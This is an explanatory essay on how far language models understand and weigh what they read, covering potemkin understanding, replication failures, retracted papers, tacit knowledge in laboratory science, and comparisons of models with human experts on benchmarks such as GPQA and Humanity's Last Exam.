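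"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so one or two good questions will expose it. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct one. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on those questions must be *f\**. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but its own *f* differs from *f\** elsewhere. If models can do this, passing a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

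To measure how often this happens, the researchers used definitions as keystones and asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. For concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of the tasks that required producing an example and 40 per cent of those that required editing one. They also misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. The published failure rate for classification is 55 per cent because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 100.

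The researchers also asked models to write an example and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether the example was valid. The table gives results for three models, without the doubling. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason before it answers.

| Model | Examples misclassified | Failed to produce a valid example | Failed to edit correctly | Disagreed with its own example |
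|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

Reasoning made DeepSeek's model more consistent with itself, but hardly better at applying concepts and worse at editing. This comparison covers only one pair of models, both now old.

The study's weakest point is that it didn't give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, and they show some mistakes that no such person would make. But the psychology part of the test roughly required agreeing with an expert about whether somebody on Reddit was committing, for example, the sunk cost fallacy. Plenty of psychology students who can define that fallacy would still disagree with the expert, and some of the failures in the study are probably disagreements like these.

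Newer studies with better controls for this still find a gap. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean on questions that needed the same knowledge but required different levels of skill in applying it. When given that knowledge, all but one of the models got at least 83 per cent of the moderately demanding questions right, but scores on the most demanding questions still ranged from 63 to 94 per cent.

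*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took calculations that a model could do and changed the conditions so that the usual method no longer applied. The weakest of nine set-ups failed 36 per cent of these altered calculations and the strongest failed 3 per cent. Letting a model reason always helped but never solved the problem completely, and it didn't prompt the model to check whether the usual method still applied. Still, the large difference between set-ups makes it hard to believe that language models are simply incapable of applying what they have learned.

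Stories can test the same thing. Imagine that Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, not knowing that the crisps are mouldy. A model may correctly answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould, yet predict that she will complain to the cashier. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on stories of this type a Llama model was right 99.4 per cent of the time about what characters knew, but only 27.5 per cent of the time when it had to use that to predict or judge what they did. The gap for other models was as small as 21 percentage points, and on another set of stories it almost disappeared. Some kinds of prompting narrowed the gap, so the models evidently had some of the ability but weren't using it.

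Reasoning can also lead a model to overlook omissions in what it reads. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a technical definition from which researchers had removed a crucial phrase, while at least one simpler model rejected it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing condition in its own reasoning and then marked the incomplete definition as correct. Marcus and Davis wanted machines to fill gaps when reading *Farmer Boy*, but doing so can hide errors when a model is checking whether a text is correct.

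Russell had asked for chemistry problems solved "for the right reasons". These results show that this is hard to check, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always determine its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled", although it also mentions that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

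### How much of the record is wrong

A machine that understood everything it read would still have read many false claims. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did, and their effects were on average half as large.

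More recent projects have covered other fields. SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, repeated studies from 164 papers across the social and behavioural sciences and replicated the results of about half the papers. A cancer biology project completed in 2021 repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers and found that the typical effect was 85 per cent smaller than the original. In 2025 a group of Brazilian laboratories reported that between 15 and 45 per cent of several dozen biomedical experiments replicated, depending on the definition of success.

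A replication can fail even when the original finding is true. The second team may have used different participants or made a mistake, or the effect may be too small for the new study to detect. These projects also covered only particular journals and types of experiment, so their rates don't necessarily apply to physics or to large drug trials. Still, a reader who believed every significant result in a psychology journal would often be wrong.

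Training on text doesn't by itself teach a model to be sceptical, because training rewards the model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. When Mitchell gave a small version of GPT-2 the false sentence "Vaccines have been shown to cause autism", it continued with a fluent paragraph of further falsehoods and links to two real papers unrelated to vaccines. Today's chatbots reject that claim, but it is an easy case because many web articles explain why it is false, whereas few people have written anything about the errors in an ordinary paper.

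### Retracted papers and conflicting sources

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously mistaken, and a careful reader can check whether a paper has been retracted. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues had a small version of GPT-4o assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or the concerns, and most of the papers got high marks. When the researchers asked about specific claims from some of the retracted papers, the model rated the claim as probably true about two thirds of the time.

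The model may never have seen a paper's retraction notice, which is often on a different page, and it may have read many later papers that cite the work as sound. Search doesn't necessarily help. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2025 that several AI research tools with access to the literature had cited retracted papers without a warning. A program can easily check every reference against a database of retractions, and at least one of the companies had begun to do so, but no database lists the much larger number of papers that are wrong and have not been retracted.

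When sources disagree, models judge them differently from the way a scientist would. In 2024 Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages on opposite sides of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The models tended to favour the page that seemed most relevant to the question, and scientific references or a neutral tone had little effect. In an earlier study, Jian Xie and colleagues found that models readily accepted a single coherent document that contradicted what they had learned in training, but favoured what they had learned when given documents on both sides.

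*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model detects missing information but accepts whatever fills the gap. Such a model is easy to mislead. Researchers removed the price from an arithmetic problem and asked for the total in dollars. When they added an irrelevant fact, that Jones was born in Ohio, the model correctly replied that it couldn't calculate a total. When they added an invented price, "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. Most people would do the same, since the question told them to assume the price. More worryingly, models sometimes attributed an invented figure to the passage they had been given.

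Reasoning seems to help models check whether a source is relevant to a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 set-ups on citations in legal briefs. All of them caught at least 93 per cent of what they were looking for in easy cases, but between 52 and 83 per cent in hard cases. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, it improved from 64 to 82 per cent on the hard cases without raising more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms, about 5 per cent, but caught only 54 per cent of the hard cases.

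### Predicting what will replicate

People are fairly good at guessing which findings will replicate. Several replication projects let researchers bet on the results in advance, and a 2021 analysis of 103 findings from four of these projects reported that the betting markets predicted the outcome correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Sensible bettors distrust small samples, surprising claims and results that only just reached statistical significance.

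Machines can make similar predictions from the papers alone. In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi trained a program on the text of psychology papers with known replication results, and it predicted the results of other replications about as accurately as the markets. The program learned from word patterns rather than by following the argument. Researchers who knew that a journal used it could presumably learn to write in the style it scored highly.

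Newer language models are difficult to test fairly because they have probably been trained on the results of every famous replication. One way around this is to use unpublished experiments. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of 70 survey experiments and asked it to predict the effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the correlation was no lower for the unpublished studies. GPT-4 did slightly better than members of the public who made the same forecasts. Predicting effects is different from predicting replication, but a model that can roughly predict results gives us good reason to be suspicious of a paper that reports something very different.

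### Hormones and heart disease

A well-known conflict in medicine shows how much a reader may have to check. In 2000 the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed tens of thousands of American nurses for up to 20 years, reported that women taking hormones after the menopause had about a 39 per cent lower risk of serious heart disease than women who had never taken them. Two years later the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with 16,608 participants, found that women on hormones had 29 per cent more heart disease than women on a placebo.

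The trial deserves more weight because it assigned women to hormones at random, while the nurses chose for themselves. Women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and to see their doctors more often, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. But the studies also differ in other ways, which a reader would need to look for before simply trusting the trial.

The effect was small in absolute terms. An increase of 29 per cent meant 37 cases of heart disease a year for every 10,000 women instead of 30. The estimate was also uncertain, and the trial's final analysis reduced it to 24 per cent.

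The two studies also differed in the hormones women took and when they started them. Women in the trial took oestrogen combined with a progestin, while many of the nurses took oestrogen alone. A companion trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on heart disease. The women in the trial were 63 on average, most of them many years past the menopause, whereas the nurses had usually started hormones soon after it.

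The least obvious difference is in how the nurses' study classified women. It asked about hormones every two years and compared current users with women who had never taken them. If a woman started taking hormones and had a heart attack a few months later, the study could still count her as a non-user. It could therefore miss early harm, and the trial had found the most harm in the first year.

In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if it had come from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't. The apparent 39 per cent benefit shrank to 4 per cent, well within the margin of error. In the first two years, women who started hormones had 42 per cent more heart disease, though that estimate was very uncertain too. The method of analysis had caused much of the conflict, and the women's ages probably explained some of the rest.

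A current language model can probably recite most of this, because epidemiologists teach it to students. A much better test would be to give it two obscure papers that disagree and that nobody has reconciled. To do what Hernán did, a model would have to consider what happened to women between questionnaires, although the abstracts of the two papers he reconciled give no reason to.

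## What do experts know that was never written down?

Hernán could reconcile the two hormone studies because the nurses had reported every two years whether they were taking hormones. Much of what experts rely on has left no such record. Tacit knowledge is what a practitioner can do or recognise but has not written down, and perhaps cannot. Buying journals or scanning archives would not give a machine this knowledge, so it is the most direct challenge to the premise that people have recorded most of what they know.

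### Riding a bicycle by formula

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). His best-known summary of it is "we can know more than we can tell", which infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes from a later book.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, used cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to tip over stays up by steering towards the side on which she is falling. If v is her speed and a is the angle by which she is off balance, the radius r of her curve should follow

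r ∝ v² / a

so at twice the speed she needs a radius four times as large. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and memorising it wouldn't help a beginner to stay up. Polanyi thought much of science was similar. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and their teachers can't simply tell them what to look for. Even a written rule needs somebody who knows how to apply it, so he concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

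If people can't describe a skill, they have to pass it on in person. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi argued that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules that the master doesn't know he is following. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge* quotes his warning that an art unused for a generation is "altogether lost".

Polanyi may have meant only that people can follow rules they can't state, which is plainly true. Or he may have meant, more strongly, that nobody could ever state some of these rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1968 that if someone knows how to do something, there must be an answer to the question of how one does it. If a machine could do the same thing, he argued, its program would describe the skill.

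Programs can now recognise faces and find tumours in X-rays, but they learned to do this from huge numbers of labelled pictures, and no amount of reading about X-rays would have been enough. The programs' parameters describe the skill only in a very thin sense, because no medical student could learn anything by studying them. Fodor may be right that every skill has a description, but a machine that learns by reading can't learn from a description that nobody has written down.

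Reading can, however, teach a skill that people practice by writing. A language model produces grammatical English even though no grammar book contains all the rules, because nearly every sentence in its training corpus is an example of them. In the same way, it can learn how lawyers draft a contract. Glassblowers don't practice their skill by writing, so text contains no comparable examples of it.

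### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins found the best-known evidence for tacit knowledge in science by asking physicists how they had copied a new laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied the TEA laser, which produces a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide at about ordinary air pressure. Raising the pressure makes a gas laser more powerful, but the electricity that energises the gas then tends to jump across it in an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, solved this by sending very short pulses of electricity across the laser instead of along it. Origin had a working laser in early 1968 and announced it two years later.

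The equipment for a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was obvious when the laser worked. Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America. Physicists had published a good deal about the laser by then, but nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even counting internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that copied the laser successfully had been in touch with one that already had it working, through visits, phone calls or people who moved between them.

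Physicists deliberately left some of the necessary details out of the papers. Collins thought they had written the early ones to establish that they had been first. A member of Origin told him that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories rarely turned visitors away, but some physicists answered their questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. Visitors often didn't know enough to ask the right questions.

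Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. A circuit diagram shows a line joining a capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but it doesn't show how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode. As Collins explained to Physics Today, the laser wouldn't work because that wire was too long and so had too much inductance, which slows changes in a current. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser would have seen and copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

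Experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. But a British group had filed some roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

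Advice from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser was not enough either. Twice, physicists told Collins that they had tried to learn from such an adviser and failed. A machine that has read everything about lasers is in much the same position as those advisers.

Collins admitted he had picked a favourable case. The field was new, so physicists hadn't learned its tricks as students, and tacit knowledge is easier to spot in equipment than in theory. He also accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without help. Since some physicists were holding information back, his study can't show how well complete and honest instructions would have worked. A later article came close to providing them, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. The American laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published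 before he knew whether the laboratory had succeeded.

The problem of the wire that was too long is also no longer tacit, because Collins has described it in print, where any language model can read about it. Such knowledge usually gets written down as a field ages, but researchers working on something new will have similar problems that no one has described yet.

### Why experts leave things out

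In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he names the three kinds relational, somatic and collective. He thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*).

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but don't. They may want to keep it secret, or they may not realise that a reader lacks it. For example, a biologist may write in a methods section only that she left some bacteria to grow "overnight". Other biologists know roughly how many hours that means, and when a few more hours would spoil the experiment. Somebody outside the field could take it to mean eight hours or eighteen.

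Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the way people's bodies and brains work. One example is balancing on a bicycle. An engineer can write the equations for it and build a machine that uses them to balance, but a person can't ride by solving equations.

People acquire collective tacit knowledge by taking part in a society, which is why Collins thought it was the hardest kind to give a machine. A cyclist in traffic has to know what a driver's glance at a junction means in that city, and whether drivers there really stop for bicycles. These conventions vary by place and change without anyone announcing it.

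Much relational knowledge stays unwritten because even the experts don't know they have it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a case that lasted about 20 years. A material's Q, or quality factor, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. A group at Moscow State University had measured values of up to 400 million in sapphire, but until 1999 nobody in the West had managed more than about 50 million.

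To measure a sapphire crystal's Q, a physicist hangs it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times how quickly the vibration fades. But the crystal also loses energy to the thread, so a badly prepared thread makes the Q look lower than it is. The thread needed a little grease, and Western researchers tried various lubricants for years. According to an editorial in Nature, they then noticed that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

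Personal contact also gave the Western physicists a reason to believe the result. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and never saw a high measurement, but came away convinced by how carefully the Russians worked. Back in Glasgow, they spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal that a Russian colleague had left them, and never came close to his figure. He then checked his notebook and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, and in June 1999, with him in their laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

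Someone who had read only the papers would have known that one laboratory had reported a remarkable figure and several others had failed to repeat it. That is usually a good reason for doubt, but here it would have been misleading. A careful reader could still have found some reason to believe the Russians, because mistakes in this experiment are much more likely to make the Q too low than too high. But the strongest reason to trust the result was what the Glasgow team saw in the laboratory.

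### Talking like an expert

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans used tacit knowledge to rank levels of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). The lowest level comes from reading, whether the source is a beer mat, popular science or research papers. Above it is interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. People acquire this by talking with practitioners over a long time. The highest level is contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

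Someone who has read all the papers in a field can rank below someone who has only talked to the people who wrote them. Collins gave an example from the study of gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed in the 1960s to have detected them, and other physicists decided that he was wrong. When he published another paper claiming evidence for them in 1996, Collins found that almost nobody in the field had read it, though to an outsider it looked like any other physics paper.

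Collins, who had followed these physicists since 1972, tested his own interactional expertise in 2006. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered the same seven questions about the field in writing. Nine other researchers in the field then read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't decide which set was the physicist's, and the other two chose Collins's.

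This test was small, with only one real physicist for comparison, and the judges couldn't ask follow-up questions. But another experiment by Collins, Evans and colleagues supports its result. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people talking about colour, could usually pass in typed conversation as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who hear very little talk about what it is like, usually could not pass as people who have it. Conversation had evidently taught the colour-blind participants a lot about an experience they had never had.

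If talk can teach so much, a language model might also acquire interactional expertise, since its training text includes many written conversations. Collins has been doubtful. In a 2024 article on artificial intelligence and the sociology of knowledge, he accepted that language models had made startling progress but argued that learning from the internet differs from growing up in a society, where people learn early whom to trust and what counts as honest. Developers have to add something like this knowledge to a model afterwards, and he thought its absence partly explained why models state made-up claims as fluently as facts. He allowed that future machines able to understand speech and recognise objects might acquire it in a more human way.

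Collins objects to how models learn, but his own test looked only at answers. If physicists couldn't tell a model's answers from a colleague's after long questioning, it would be hard to deny the model interactional expertise just because it had learned from text. Collins has a better argument in the case of Weber's paper. Physicists decided what to think of Weber largely in conversation. A model can learn about those conversations only if somebody writes about them, as Collins did, and nobody has done that for most ignored papers.

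A model that passed such a test would still lack contributory expertise. Collins could discuss gravitational-wave detectors with the people who built them, but he couldn't have built one.

### Ways to record practical knowledge

Developers can draw on more than journals. Technicians explain on forums why an experiment keeps failing, equipment manuals contain warnings about common mistakes, and people post videos of themselves doing everything from welding to surgery. *An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (2018) is an early attempt to make one such source readable by machines. It presents hundreds of labelled procedures from a public website. These are research groups' own versions of standard laboratory procedures, and besides the steps, some include warnings about the materials.

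The changes scientists make to a published procedure are especially useful because they may reveal what it left out. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark from the software company Benchling, with questions taken from real changes of this kind. But scientists don't always record why they made a change, and they can't record a habit they haven't noticed.

Video is better at capturing habits that experts don't notice. A camera in the Moscow laboratory would have recorded the physicist drawing the thread across his nose, whether or not he thought it mattered. But a machine watching the film would still have had to pick out that action from everything else he did, and the film couldn't have shown how hard he pulled the thread.

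Some scientists would like a machine to do this recording while they work. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) asked 12 scientists to imagine how AI could help with physical work. Experienced scientists had trouble passing on what they knew, partly because their notes were scattered. Junior scientists struggled with unwritten local practices when no mentor was nearby. One participant wanted a system that would notice a mistake and warn the next person who used that procedure. These were ideas for future tools, so the study doesn't show how well they would work.

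AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write problems, model answers and marking schemes for training. Builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, tried something similar in the 1980s. King recalls that the experts often couldn't explain the tacit knowledge behind their judgements. Even when they could, turning it into formal rules was slow and expensive.

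Language models make it easier to collect experts' unwritten knowledge because they can learn from examples as well as rules. A radiologist who can't explain why a shadow on a lung looks suspicious can still label a thousand X-rays as suspicious or harmless, and a program can learn from the labels. This works well for judgements that people make often and can record easily. It is much less practical for an experiment that only three laboratories in the world can do. Experts may also not be free to sell what they know if their employer regards the details as a trade secret.

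### Robots that practise

A machine could also get practical knowledge from its own experiments. Adam, the first of the robot scientists that King describes, chose experiments on yeast genes, carried them out with laboratory robots and used the results to revise its hypotheses. Its successor, Eve, used results from one round of drug tests to decide what to test next. Laboratories that work this way are now called self-driving laboratories.

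A robot can't follow an instruction to leave bacteria overnight until someone specifies the number of hours. Automating an experiment therefore forces people to write down some of the details they had left out. King and others have developed formal languages for describing laboratory actions precisely enough for a machine to carry them out.

A robot can also learn by trial and error. It could try a hundred ways of preparing a thread and record which gave the highest Q, without a Russian physicist to teach it. But it can only try what its equipment allows, and King notes that people still largely decide in advance which instruments, materials and actions these systems may use. A robot that could machine electrodes but had no access to banister rail would not have found the American group's solution. A robot's mistakes are also more serious than mistakes in text, since a wrong command can break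 equipment or hurt somebody. King still ranks human scientists above machines in their tacit understanding of experiments.

Sometimes the need for tacit knowledge disappears. By 1974 companies were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. Its physicists could then use the beam without knowing how far the capacitor should be from the electrode. Polanyi himself thought scientists relied on an expert's eye or touch only where they had not managed to replace it with a measurement. To use recorded knowledge, a machine may therefore need only part of the craft behind it, though somebody at the laser company still has to know how to build the laser.

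### A trial with novices

In a study reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with no laboratory experience to do practical biology with or without help from language models released by mid-2025. They found no significant difference between the groups on the main laboratory outcome. Collins would have predicted roughly this result, since a model that has read the procedures can explain them to a beginner but can't show her how to hold a pipette.

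The result is weaker evidence about the models themselves. Even when the model could have given the right answer, a novice may not know what to ask, misunderstand good advice, or perform one step clumsily. A trial of this size can also miss a modest benefit, and developers have since released much stronger models. An experienced biologist would probably get more from the same advice, because she already has the basic skills and can tell the model what went wrong. A trial would be much closer to what Collins studied if such biologists learned an unfamiliar technique either from a model or from a colleague who had mastered it.

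## How do machines that have read widely compare with human experts now?

The novices in that trial worked with a model, but researchers have also compared models directly with experts, mostly on written tasks rather than lab work. The results depend a great deal on which experts the researchers choose and what those experts are allowed to look up.

### Choosing the experts

Suppose a model and a pharmacologist each answer 100 questions about drugs, and she gets 90 right to the model's 80. If both then answer 100 questions about contract law, the model will win easily. With a search engine and an hour for each question, she would narrow the gap. A team with an equally good specialist for each subject would beat the model in all of them.

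When a machine is compared with an expert on drugs, only the questions about drugs test whether it knows more than she does in her own field. Nobody doubts that it has read more widely. Letting her use a search engine is closer to how people really work, but search engines now often put a machine-written answer above the results, so she may be getting help from the machine she is being compared with. A team of a thousand specialists is the hardest to beat, but no hospital or law firm can keep that many on call.

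MMLU, a benchmark from 2020 with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law, shows how much the choice of human comparison matters. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created it, found that ordinary people recruited online got 34.5 per cent right. They estimated that specialists would get about 90 per cent if each answered only in their own subject. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023, slightly below the estimate for specialists but almost certainly higher than any one person would score across all the subjects. The best models have since passed 90 per cent, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

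### Questions that a search engine can't answer

MMLU has a weakness as a test of expertise, because anyone with a search engine could find many of the answers. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that they meant to be "Google-proof". People with PhDs or working towards them wrote the questions. Then other experts in the same field tried to answer them, as did highly educated people from other fields, who could use the web but not a language model.

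*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders got only 34 per cent of the four-choice questions right, after spending an average of more than half an hour on each. Guessing would have got them 25 per cent. The experts got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised.

So one benchmark contains most of the possible comparisons. A physicist who took the whole exam would do well in physics and badly in the other two subjects. If each subject had a third of the questions, she would score about

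(65 + 34 + 34) / 3 ≈ 44 per cent

even with a search engine for the parts outside her field. A team of one physicist, one chemist and one biologist would score 65 per cent.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues kept a question if the experts who checked it could answer it and most of the outsiders couldn't. Their own human scores on the subset are misleading because they chose the questions partly by who got them right. OpenAI got a fairer figure in 2024 by recruiting new experts with PhDs, who answered about 70 per cent of the Diamond questions correctly.

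When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on Diamond, which was better than an outsider with a search engine but much worse than an expert. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 78 per cent in 2024, higher than the recruited experts. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 96 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. That score means it got about eight questions wrong, and some of those may be faulty.

On this test, the best machines beat a specialist in her own field, and they would beat a team of one specialist per field. The questions have been public since 2023, and it is hard to know how much seeing them in training has raised newer models' scores. A larger reservation is that experts rarely get problems in the test's format, which lists one correct answer that somebody already knew alongside three wrong ones.

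### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released a much harder exam called Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote its 2,500 questions, three quarters of which require a short answer rather than a choice from a list. About two fifths are in mathematics. Others ask for a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone, or the number of pairs of tendons that a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

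The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that models couldn't answer. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first, and the organisers rejected it if the models got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and human reviewers chose the final set from these. Early scores were therefore bound to be low, with GPT-4o getting 2.7 per cent and o1 getting 8 per cent. These scores don't measure how much of what experts know the models also knew, because the organisers had already removed the questions that leading models could answer.

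Nobody seems to have published a human score for the whole exam, and it is unclear what such a score would mean. Each contributor could answer at least their own question, but an expert on hummingbirds would probably leave nearly all the rest blank. In effect, the exam compares a machine with a thousand specialists who each chose their own question, which is about as unfair to the machine as a comparison could be. It is also the closest that any well-known exam comes to comparing a machine with a team covering every field.

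The filter also let in faulty questions. If a contributor's official answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the model appears to have failed, and the question goes through. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions people submit have a wrong official answer, and models fail all of these and 14 per cent of the sound ones. The share of faulty questions among those that pass is then

5 / (5 + 0.14 × 95) ≈ 27 per cent

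before any person has looked at them. Human reviewers could catch some, but the organisers didn't expect reviewers to check every solution in full.

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds programs for reading scientific papers, checked chemistry and biology answers from Humanity's Last Exam for such errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 per cent of them were wrong or misleading when judged against the published literature.

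The organisers disputed this figure. Their own audit found that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4 per cent of the public questions, and a separate review of questions on biology, chemistry and health put the figure at about 18 per cent. If they had counted a question as faulty whenever a single reviewer objected, they would have got 25 per cent, close to what FutureHouse found. In several cases one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, which showed that the official answer was right. The organisers also pointed out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so a reviewer wouldn't find the answer in the literature. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that part of the exam tests whether a machine can guess unpublished experimental results.

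Later checks have also found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions were incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689 with the expertise they had. Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so these results don't show that most of the official answers are false.

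One repaired question was about a method for generating text faster, in which one model drafts each token and a second model accepts or rejects it. The second model accepts a token with probability

min(1, p₂ / p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models give it. The question asked how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was "less than always", because computer chips introduce small rounding differences. But if the models are identical, p₁ equals p₂ and the probability is exactly 1. A model that understood the method would have lost the mark.

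Repairing the exam raised every model's score. GPT-5.2 went from 33 to 43 per cent overall, and from 14 to 52 per cent on the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed. The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed items, a measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28. Most of the team work for Alibaba, whose models are tested on the exam. They also used several models' answers to help find mistakes, which could have biased the repairs towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

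By September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 61.4 per cent on the original exam's text-only questions. If 15 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect candidate would score only about 85 per cent, so Opus 5.5 had earned most of the achievable marks. That month the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. The best score on it so far is 80.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2, followed by 72.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Most other models score far lower, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at 44.9 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 23.2 per cent, although all of their developers can train on much the same public text.

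### Answering questions from the literature

In an exam, someone else has chosen the question and knows the answer, but a researcher who wants to know what is known about a gene has to find the papers and work out what they show together. *AI4Research* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats understanding a single paper and surveying many as separate tasks. Machines have competed with experts at both, and in these tests the experts could look things up too.

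Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse published the first strong result in 2024. Their program, PaperQA2, searched for papers, picked out relevant passages and wrote an answer with references. They tested it on 248 multiple-choice biology questions whose answers appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in biology answered questions from the same set, with full access to the internet and journals.

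PaperQA2 and the biologists answered about the same share of the questions correctly, 66 and 68 per cent respectively. But PaperQA2 declined to answer more often, and it got 85 per cent of the questions it attempted right, against 74 per cent for the biologists. Its answers are therefore more reliable for somebody who has to act on them. This is notable because language models readily guess when they answer from memory.

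PaperQA2 also wrote encyclopaedia articles about human genes. Biologists checked statements from these and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, without knowing where each statement came from. The sources supported 86 per cent of the cited statements in PaperQA2's articles and 71 per cent of those in Wikipedia's. This is a weaker test than a comparison with experts, because volunteers write Wikipedia and few of them specialise in the gene they are writing about.

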